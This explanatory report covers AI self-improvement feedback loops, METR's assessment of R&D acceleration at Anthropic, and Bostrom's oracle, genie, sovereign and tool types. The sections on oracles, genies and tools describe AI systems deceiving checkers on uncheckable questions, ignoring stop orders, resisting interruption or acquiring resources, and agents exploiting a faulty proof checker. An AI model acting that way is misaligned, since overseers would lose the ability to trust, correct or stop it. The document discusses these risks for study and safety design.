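The last route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. It can begin long before AI replaces human researchers. Genewein and colleagues think a mild form is plausibly already happening, as models produce training data for their successors. The main obstacles are that new ideas become harder to find and that researchers must test them. An AI that proposes a thousand experiments in an afternoon still needs the chips to run them and a way to tell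 which results matter. Of the four routes, this one could change the date most because it could speed up progress itself, while the others mostly rely on the progress people make.

### When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Whether progress speeds up depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

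A loop with only two links shows why. Suppose a 1% gain in AI ability adds a% to the effective amount of research, because better systems do more of the work. Suppose also that 1% more research eventually adds r% to ability, where r is low once the easy ideas have been found. One trip around the loop then turns a 1% gain in ability into a further gain of (a × r)%.

- If a × r is greater than 1, each gain leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates without any further help from people.
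- If a × r is less than 1, each gain leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless people keep adding money, chips or staff.

The returns to research, r, therefore have to be greater than 1/a. If AI did all the research and the amount of research grew in step with its ability, a would be 1 and r would have to exceed 1. If people still did much of the work, a would be lower and r would have to be higher.

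A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If the product is one half, a 1% gain made by people leads to another half a percent, then a quarter, and so on. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so the loop doubles the effect of people's work. Over the long run, progress would be twice as fast as without the loop, but it would still depend on people.

Progress soon differs greatly between the two sides of the threshold. Suppose ability doubles in the first year. Ten doublings would take about 3.2 years if each took 70% as long as the one before, but about 70 years if each took 40% longer. In the faster case, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years and four months, which is a "singularity" in the mathematical sense. No physical process can do this. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems normally slows well before that point and follows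 an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where automated AI research would begin to slow, so the slowdown might come before superintelligence or long after it.

Both elasticities can change over time. The first rises as AI takes over more kinds of research, and the second falls as good ideas become scarce. A loop could start below the threshold, cross it when AI can run whole projects, and fall back below it years later.

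Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated from existing data in September 2026 that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. They also separate narrow ability from broad ability. AI might become much better at tests of AI research while improving little at other economically valuable work. The loop could then speed up progress on the tests without bringing superintelligence much closer, since superintelligence is defined by breadth.

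### METR's study of Anthropic

Most of the data needed to measure the loop belongs to the AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on some of it. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, worked with Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its results on 5 November. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

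In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes at length METR's account of the access Anthropic gave it. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, records of code written, and internal documents on work that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject met frequently with the METR team and helped with the analysis. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

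Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some members disagreed with this estimate, and the team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3.

The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that the company's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7, when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

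These unreleased models make it more likely that Anthropic's change of pace is lasting. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training finished between July and October. The public models alone could be explained by one large jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

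METR had expected Anthropic to find it hard to accelerate by this much. Returns to research diminish, and past progress depended heavily on growing computing power, so the company would have needed a remarkable increase in something else. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

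METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that the company's staff could not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. One of them told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. People still choose the direction of the work. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". But METR also saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

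AI tools can bring superintelligence closer. A system that writes code on request and leaves the decisions to people can speed up AI research, so the loop in which AI helps build better AI does not require an agent that designs its successor.

Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Both the staff's figure and the smaller one could still be true, because staff may well have been thinking only of the work that AI speeds up. By the formula for partly sped-up work, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes only about twice as fast.

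Other gains in coding also translate into smaller gains in research. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. The effect on the company's overall progress would be smaller still if other parts of the work had not sped up.

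METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. However, it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

### Redactions and Anthropic's earlier figures

In return for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published study. METR submitted about a hundred pages and says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include a detailed description of the data and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose where a redaction affected a conclusion, but not what the missing evidence was. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

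Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the information was also commercially sensitive. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. Both reasons may be sincere, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to tell whether the hidden evidence supports a figure of two better than the public evidence does.

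The published evidence would also have given a different impression a few months earlier. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

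In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

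In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's previous risk report. It found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. These criticisms make it less likely that METR simply accepted Anthropic's view of itself, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

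### How reliable is the twofold estimate?

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

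The lower figure may partly reflect an unusual starting point. If Anthropic made slow progress before October 2025 for reasons specific to the company, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Some of the twofold change would then come from Anthropic catching up, and that part would not apply to the whole industry.

A more basic objection is that the index rewards work with answers a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests, but a program can pass its tests without being useful. In a March note, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Many research decisions, such as which question to ask next, are harder to check than code.

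Data from companies' everyday work supports this objection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI and Google figures on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that real work is messier than benchmarks and that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has released less, so his findings do not directly contradict METR's. Progress on well-specified tasks could have doubled at Anthropic while AI improved slowly at messy work everywhere.

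The estimate could also be too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates appear to have increased again recently, and continued automation of research tasks could push them higher. METR notes that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, the opposite of what Naam's argument implies.

The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, but the evidence for a factor of two is much weaker, and the public cannot check whether AI caused most of the speedup. Even if all three claims are right, a doubled pace does not show that self-improvement has become self-sustaining. In the two-link loop, a product of one half is enough to double the long-run pace. A single large gain in productivity could also speed up progress for a while, then wear off as the remaining improvements became harder. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether the pace keeps rising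 after accounting for computing power and staff numbers.

### What faster progress would do to the date

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the rate of progress before October 2025. How much sooner an acceleration would bring it depends on the size of the acceleration, and even more on whether it lasts.

| Speed compared with the old rate | Time to make ten years of old-rate progress |
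|---|---|
| Constant at 1.3 times | 7.7 years |
| Constant at 2 times | 5 years |
| Constant at 3 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 times for one year, then the old rate again | 9 years |
| 2 times at first, then doubling every year | 2.2 years |

In the last case, the speed after t years is 2 × 2ᵗ, and the progress made in T years is the area under that curve:

2 × (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2

Setting this equal to ten gives T ≈ 2.2. The first year brings 2.9 years' worth of progress and the second 5.8. METR has not forecast that the speed will double every year, and one year of data could not establish that it will. The example shows why forecasters who agree about the present can disagree by years about what comes next, as they did after METR's results appeared.

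The starting figure of ten years is also a guess. It is measured in years of progress on well-specified tasks, which may be the wrong unit if the remaining steps require skills that are hard to test. The last step might then take much longer than the table's estimate, and AI might even remain a "normal technology" to which societies adapt gradually.

People could also choose to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this on 12 September, while METR was still working. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If METR is right that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, limiting the size of training runs would not by itself undo it. Companies would also have to limit how they use AI in their own research, or how much computing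 power they give to experiments, both of which are much harder for outsiders to see than a new data centre.

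## Which roles could a superintelligent system fill?

In his book, Bostrom sorts superintelligent systems into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives in the world. A tool is a system that, like a spreadsheet, was not designed to pursue goals.

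The names of these types describe how a system takes instructions, not how capable it is, and limited versions already exist. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as an oracle for arithmetic. In *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for the online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) points out that even an AI with an office job and no wish to take over the world would be a sovereign. A member of the group suggested industrial robots as examples of genies and automated trading systems as examples of sovereigns.

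### Reducing malaria deaths with each type

Suppose a health minister wants to reduce malaria deaths in her country. If the system serves as a tool, her staff enter the budget, past case records and a measure of success. The system compares thousands of ways to divide the money among bed nets, insecticide spraying and drugs, and ranks them. The staff choose one, not necessarily the top-ranked one, and carry it out.

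With an oracle, the minister can ask a broader question, such as how the country could halve malaria deaths in five years. The answer might be a complete plan with ideas that nobody at the ministry had considered. The oracle does nothing more after answering, and the ministry can reject the plan, ask another question or start buying nets.

If the minister has a genie, she commands it to halve deaths within five years on a fixed budget. The genie picks the plan, orders the nets, hires the spraying teams and moves drugs between clinics. When deaths have halved, it stops and waits for her next command.

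The government gives a sovereign a mandate once, perhaps to protect the health of the population, and the sovereign then acts without further commands. It decides whether malaria should come first and how far to reduce it, and when malaria becomes rare, it moves on to tuberculosis. It might decide that the malaria budget would save more lives if spent on clean water, and the minister might have no way to overrule it.

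| Type | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses the plan | Who acts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The minister | Her staff, from ranked options | The ministry | When the calculation ends |
| Oracle | The minister | The oracle proposes, the ministry decides | The ministry | After each answer |
| Genie | The minister | The genie | The genie | After each command |
| Sovereign | The government sets a mandate, the sovereign chooses goals within it | The sovereign | The sovereign | At no set point |

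A user might not notice any difference between a tool and an oracle. "Oracle" describes a system's output, while "tool" describes how the system works inside. As Grace notes, an oracle could be a tool without goals or an agent whose designers let it act only by answering questions.

### What people have to specify

Bostrom thinks an oracle could have the comparatively simple goal of giving truthful answers without manipulating anyone, and otherwise having little effect on the world. Designers could limit it to a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps. They would still need to score it carefully, because an oracle that aims for the highest accuracy across all its questions has a reason to steer people towards easy ones. He suggests giving it the goal of answering a single question, already in its memory, and then shutting down. People would reset the machine to ask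 another question.

Even these rules could fail. A rule about "designated resources" depends on human concepts that a superintelligence's discoveries might overturn, as discoveries in chemistry overturned the concept of phlogiston. Nobody knows how to write a rule that would keep its intended meaning after such a change.

The main advantage of an oracle is that people can box it, or confine it so that it affects the world only through a narrow channel. They can also check its answers. Bostrom suggests building several oracles with different code and information, preventing them from communicating, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. Their differences and isolation would make it hard for them to coordinate on the same lie.

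Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs. Where checking is expensive, people can check a random sample. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is about

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of an oracle's answers were wrong, sixty checked answers would all be correct only about 5% of the time, so sixty correct answers are good evidence that the error rate is lower. But this test works only for questions whose answers people can check. A deceptive oracle could recognize which questions people can't check and lie only on those.

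A genie has to understand much more about what people want. If the minister commands it to halve recorded malaria deaths, it could obey by closing the clinics that record them. Bostrom therefore wants a genie to follow the intention behind a command rather than its literal wording. Boxing also loses most of its benefit, because a genie has to act in the world to be useful.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. A genie can ask the user questions before and during a task, if it recognizes that an instruction is ambiguous. It also doesn't need to be as powerful as possible, because a limited task takes limited effort. Halving malaria deaths in one country is a limited task, whereas making people as healthy as possible could use any amount of money and computing power.

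A sovereign is the most demanding type to design. Its designers cannot confine it, and they may have only one chance to get its goals right, though Bostrom thinks the need to get the goals right the first time applies to the other types to some extent. Writing down everything people value looks hopeless, so he considers "indirect normativity", in which the designers specify a way of working out the right goals and leave the details to the system. But the designers could also build in protection against the people around it, by making it resist anyone who tried to take it over and by giving no person or group special influence over what it does.

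With a tool, people specify a formal test of success and let the software search for something that passes. Bostrom warns that the search may find a solution that passes in a way nobody wanted, and the ministry's staff could then carry out a disastrous plan just as a genie could. He also warns that a very powerful search may involve planning how to search, and that such a plan might include acquiring more computers and stopping people from interrupting it.

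Bostrom's evidence that searches produce strange solutions comes from much weaker systems. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator without a capacitor, a part that had seemed indispensable. The resulting circuit worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. This makes unintended solutions plausible, but it is only weak evidence that a search would protect itself from interruption. Bostrom concludes that it may be better to build an agent deliberately, with goals that programmers can inspect. Eric Drexler's proposal for many specialized AI services and Bengio's Scientist AI take the opposite approach.

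### Why the types may be closer in safety than they look

Bostrom would rank the oracle as safer than the genie, and the genie as safer than the sovereign, if control were the only concern. He doubts this ranking partly because each type can do the work of another. A genie that receives only questions is in effect an oracle, and an oracle can replace a genie by giving step-by-step instructions or writing the genie's source code. If the minister's staff follow an oracle's malaria plan line by line without understanding it, the result may be much the same as if a genie had acted.

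Being able to tell a genie to stop also protects people less than it seems to. It helps when the genie has made an ordinary mistake and still obeys commands, but if carrying out the current command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore the order.

A genie could describe the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation, but designers who could build such a preview for a genie could also build one for a sovereign. Grace doubts that a preview would help much. The future is complicated, so the genie would have to summarize it, and to do that it would need to know which details might upset the minister. A preview is therefore useful when the genie knows what the minister might object to but is unsure whether she would. If the genie misunderstands her values and doesn't know it, the summary may leave out the details she needed to hear.

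The people who control an AI can also be dangerous. An oracle or a genie could give its operator enormous power, even if it worked perfectly. A sovereign that gives nobody special influence would offer some protection against a corrupt or foolish operator. On similar grounds, one member of the reading group argued for an AI with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) notes its finding that most intuitively appealing approaches to safety would be surprisingly dangerous. He adds that none of the book's better solutions is detailed enough to implement soon. The doubts about oracles are therefore not an argument for building a sovereign.

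Bostrom's arguments are also weaker for systems that are only somewhat superhuman. Engineers might still cut the power to a genie that ignored an order to stop. The delay between an answer and an action has some value too, because it gives the ministry time to show the oracle's plan to doctors and try it in one district first. Bostrom thinks the speed gained by letting a genie act directly hardly justifies weaker boxing, though he leaves the final ranking open. An oracle is probably safer than a genie of equal ability if people check its answers carefully, and the advantage shrinks as they check less.

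### Autonomy levels

Bostrom's types combine how far a system pursues goals with how much say people keep in what it does, which Grace treats as separate properties. Systems that pursue goals more usually leave people less say, since a machine that gets less direction from people must direct itself more. Grace's exception is an AI that continually reads scientific papers and turns them into accurate, engaging books. It could run with little oversight without trying to bring about any particular outcome.

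Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* (2023) includes a scale for the second property alone. It has five levels, which *Defining AI Agents* summarizes by the AI's role in its work with a person. In the malaria campaign they might look like this:

| Level | Division of work | At the health ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person fully controls the task and automates minor parts of it | Staff use AI to tidy up case reports |
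| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Staff ask where drug resistance will spread |
| 3. Collaborator | People and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | They draft and revise the campaign together |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, while people give guidance or do parts of the work | The AI runs the campaign and officials talk to village leaders |
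| 5. Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | The AI runs the whole campaign alone |

The word "tool" is narrower here than in Bostrom's list. An oracle that worked out how to eradicate malaria would be only a consultant on this scale, because it would wait for someone to ask. The level doesn't measure how difficult or important the work is.

Scales of this kind are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of companies' own AI agents, traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation, which show how such a scale can support regulation. The framework itself requires stricter controls for agents with higher autonomy.

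Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible. An AI that cannot keep track of a supply chain cannot sensibly run a malaria campaign alone, but a more capable one might. They add that a lower level may be preferable for some tasks, for safety or other reasons, even when the AI could handle a higher one. A ministry might use its most capable system only as a consultant because a mistake would kill people, or because citizens want elected officials to make the decisions.

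This claim is about what is possible, not what people will choose. Competition could push them towards the highest level of autonomy their systems can manage. The five levels that Feng and colleagues propose, like those of Morris and colleagues, mainly describe how people and AI share a given task, and don't measure how much of the world the task covers. For example, a fully autonomous agent might only schedule spraying in one district, while a consultant might advise a president on everything.

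### Advisers to leaders

A superintelligent adviser would be an oracle for people who hold power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and they consider how much such advisers could help if it did. To show the strain on decision-makers, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that even a 24-hour limit in the real crisis would have led to a different and much riskier course.

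MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the speed of good decisions. For example, a key US meeting on authorizing a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An adviser that analysed the results in a second would not have shortened the notice period.

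An AI adviser's influence depends on its design and on how much time the leader has. The adviser has no formal authority, but a leader with 20 minutes to decide has no time to check its reasoning and may simply follow its advice. A minister with a five-year malaria plan has time to consult other experts.

AI advisers also cannot help with problems that arise before the advisers exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments start building and testing AI tools for decision-making now and remove rules that make these tools needlessly hard to use. They also think some agreements, such as those on sharing power, are feasible only before the rapid progress begins.

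### A workforce of many copies

A superintelligence might work more like the staff of a large organization than like a single machine, which is how Bostrom's types are easiest to picture. Anthropic's Dario Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes it as countless highly intelligent models that use computers, complete weeks-long tasks without human supervision and work with one another.

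Such a workforce could grow very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. If AI did 1% as much research as people and that ratio grew tenfold each year, AI would do as much as people after two years and ten times as much after three. An organization might have little time to go from managing a few AI assistants to employing mostly AI.

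In the malaria campaign, a separate copy might manage each clinic's drug supply while others forecast outbreaks or negotiate with suppliers. Together they could run the health service without any copy needing more authority than a clerk. If each of 10,000 copies referred one decision a day to a person, and an official could review fifty a day, the ministry would need 200 officials just to review decisions, or 20,000 if there were a million copies.

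The ministry could have some copies supervise others. Feng and colleagues allow for this by defining "user" to include other AI agents. Every copy might then have a supervisor that approves its serious decisions, with a human only at the top. An organization chart that shows approval at every step may therefore mislead readers about how much people control.

### Legal roles

Kolt, a law professor, asks what AI agents would become in the legal system as they grow more capable and independent. His main example is a company founder who hires a team of AI agents instead of staff. One collects market data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third writes financial forecasts for investors.

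These agents are subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with the law or break it. Any AI that can act has this role, even if nobody grants it. The data collector may violate a website's terms of service, and overly optimistic forecasts may amount to fraud. The agents have no legal personhood, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for actions that nobody supervised.

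The agents become consumers of law when they use it for their own tasks. One might sign a contract for data, negotiate a patent licence or sue a supplier who fails to deliver. Kolt acknowledges significant legal obstacles to AI agents going to court, so suing is more speculative than buying data.

AI can also produce and enforce law. Current systems can draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of a judge, though their use in courts is controversial. Kolt warns that legal rules could become more centralized and brittle, and that AI agents could help shape the rules that govern them. He also thinks AI's ability to handle information and enforce rules could both strengthen and weaken legal institutions.

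These roles differ greatly in scope. A genie that buys bed nets for the ministry is subject to import law and uses contract law, and its purchases bind only the ministry and its suppliers. If the same system wrote the rules on spraying and fined households that refused, its decisions would bind everyone in the country. Even if it asked an official to approve each rule, it would have far more influence over people's lives than a system that bought nets with full autonomy.

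### Autonomy and breadth of authority

Autonomy and breadth of authority can therefore vary independently. The placements below are approximate because a role such as "agent" covers both small and very large jobs.

| Role | Autonomy | Breadth of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (Bostrom) | Low during use, though a powerful search may plan its own work | None; people decide what to do with the result |
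| Oracle | Low; people ask each question and act on the answer | None formally; influence over any subject people ask about |
| Genie | High during a command, none between commands | As wide as the command |
| Sovereign | Full, with no set end | Very wide |
| Tool (Morris and colleagues) | Very low | Minor parts of one task |
| Consultant | Low | Substantial work on request |
| Collaborator | Medium | Shared control of a task |
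| Expert | High, with human guidance | Most of a task |
| Agent | Full | From one small job to a whole institution |
| Adviser to leaders | Low | None formally; influence over the largest decisions |
| Workforce of copies | Low to full, depending on who supervises | Narrow for each copy, potentially very wide for all together |
| Subject of law | Any level at which the system acts | As wide as its actions |
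| Consumer of law | Medium to full | The parties to a contract or lawsuit |
| Producer or enforcer of law | Low for drafting, high for ruling or punishing | Everyone under the law |

One system can fill several of these roles at once. The ministry's AI might advise the minister on the malaria budget, spend the money as a genie, sign contracts with suppliers and draft the rules for auditing them. Thousands of its copies might also work in the clinics. An official who approved each role separately might find every request reasonable and still give one system control of the budget, the spending and the audit.

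## Could a superintelligent system remain a tool?

The ministry could avoid this by using its AI only for advice and leaving the spending, contracts and rules to people. Researchers disagree about whether this could last if the adviser were superintelligent. The best arguments that it could come from four proposals. Holden Karnofsky would build software that doesn't act on its own conclusions. Eric Drexler would divide the work among many limited systems, and Anthony Aguirre would have governments ban the most dangerous combination of abilities. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would train a system that has no goals.

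### Advice without action

In 2012 Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized a research group called the Singularity Institute for assuming that a very powerful AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't try to make anyone follow it. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some measure, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows it to the user, together with the intermediate results to expect and other actions that would also score well. More intelligence improves the calculation but doesn't add the step of taking the action. Karnofsky therefore thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

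This is a good argument about the last step, but it doesn't address dangers in the calculation itself. Bostrom worries that a powerful search might plan to acquire more computers, and this could happen before the tool has shown anyone an answer.

### Many limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a superintelligence made up of many AI systems rather than a single superintelligent machine. He notes that people already divide AI research into jobs such as collecting data, writing code, designing training runs and testing the results, and a separate AI system could take over each one. AI would then speed up AI research without any system having to rewrite itself.

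He calls the result comprehensive AI services. If a city wanted a new hospital, one service might propose designs, another might check that the buildings would be structurally sound, and another might predict what nurses and neighbours would dislike, but the city would choose the design. Each service would have a set task, a budget and a deadline. If no existing service met a need, people could use other services to develop a new one. Together the services could do any intellectual job at a superhuman level, although none would have a goal beyond its own task.

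AI development since then has only partly fit this picture. A single large language model can now attempt all three of the hospital jobs, so breadth no longer requires a collection of systems. Drexler's main claim still holds, because a system with broad knowledge can still be given a small task. But developers now have to keep the services separate on purpose, whereas a few years ago they had little choice but to build them separately.

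Limited services also have to be reliable. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) discusses programs that solve equations on request and treats them as primitive oracles for mathematics. A bug in such a program is not very dangerous when a mathematician uses the program on its own, but inside a larger AI system it could help that system mislead people with answers they can't easily verify. Sarma and Hay recommend connecting these programs to theorem provers, which check each step of a proof against stated axioms. In the 2026 case study, agents exploited a faulty proof checker, so the checkers need testing too.

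### Keeping three properties apart

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He thinks people can govern systems that lack at least one of the three properties. For example, a program that designs drugs may be superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot may answer questions on any subject but act only when instructed.

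Aguirre wants governments to prevent developers from combining all three properties at a superhuman level. Governments would require companies to report how much computing power they use, and would set hard caps on it for both training and running AI. Security features in the chips could help enforce the caps. He considers this feasible because only a handful of companies make specialized AI hardware. Developers who combined all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could build them.

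A fixed cap on computing power would become less effective over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then in three years a company could do under the cap what would take 27 times as much computing power today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold AI at the same level.

Aguirre's plan is the most restrictive of the four. A superintelligence is general and highly intelligent by definition, so it could be a tool on his terms only if it had little autonomy. He doesn't want to rely on that, so he would stop companies from building superintelligence until people know how to control it, and would then leave the decision whether to build it to humanity as a whole. Until then, his tools would be powerful but, in most cases, not superintelligent.

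### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio's proposal is the most detailed on how to train such a system. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people in effect makes it care about the consequences of what it writes. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes pursuing intelligence while limiting the other two components of agency, goal-directedness and the means to act.

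Suppose a banking regulator wants to know whether a bank will fail within a month. Software first converts every source into statements and labels each one as a fact or as something somebody said. A measured fall in the bank's reserves counts as a fact. If a newspaper reports that the bank is insolvent, the software records only that the newspaper made the claim. The system then has to estimate whether the bank really is insolvent, which is one possible explanation for the newspaper's claim. Unlike an ordinary language model, which learns to imitate what people write, this system learns to explain it.

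Next, a part called the world model generates theories that could explain the data. Each theory T gets a weight:

weight of T ∝ 2^(−L) · P(data | T)

Here L is the length of the theory in bits, and P(data | T) is the probability of seeing the data if the theory is true. Short theories that fit the data well get the most weight. With only two theories, the calculation might look like this:

| | Customers are making seasonal withdrawals | The bank is hiding losses |
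|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Weight for simplicity | 1 | 1/8 |
| Probability of the data | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Share of the total | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of failure if true | 2% | 11% |

The answer is 5%, the average of the two predictions weighted by each theory's share. A system that used only the more likely theory would have answered 2%. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that averaging makes a system safer, because the system then accounts for a danger even when only a less likely theory predicts it.

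No computer could list every theory, so a neural network called the inference machine learns to estimate the average directly. It can be trained on imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page although playing it well takes a large network. A computer can generate as many practice games from the rules as training requires.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal version of the design. A "Predictor" gives the probabilities, and an "Explainer" can suggest intermediate claims for the Predictor to assess, such as whether the bank's property loans have lost value. The regulator can then see some of the reasoning. A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release the answer. It includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate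 whether the release would cause a harm the designers have named.

The system could also support research without carrying it out. In the bank's case, an audit of its loans would probably distinguish between the two theories better than another month of withdrawal figures. Scientist AI would recommend the audit because it should reduce the uncertainty most. People would do the audit and add the results to the data.

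### Why it is supposed to have no goals

Training adjusts the Predictor only to explain a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens after its release can reward or penalize it, and developers must not choose between versions by comparing their effects on the world. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance. Developers can add later events to the data for a future model, but only as observations to explain.

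The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a lasting goal. Each question should have a single correct probability, given the data and the initial weights, which leaves the system no choice of answer. The exception is a question that assumes something the data rule out. The correct probability is then undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective, so Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject such questions.

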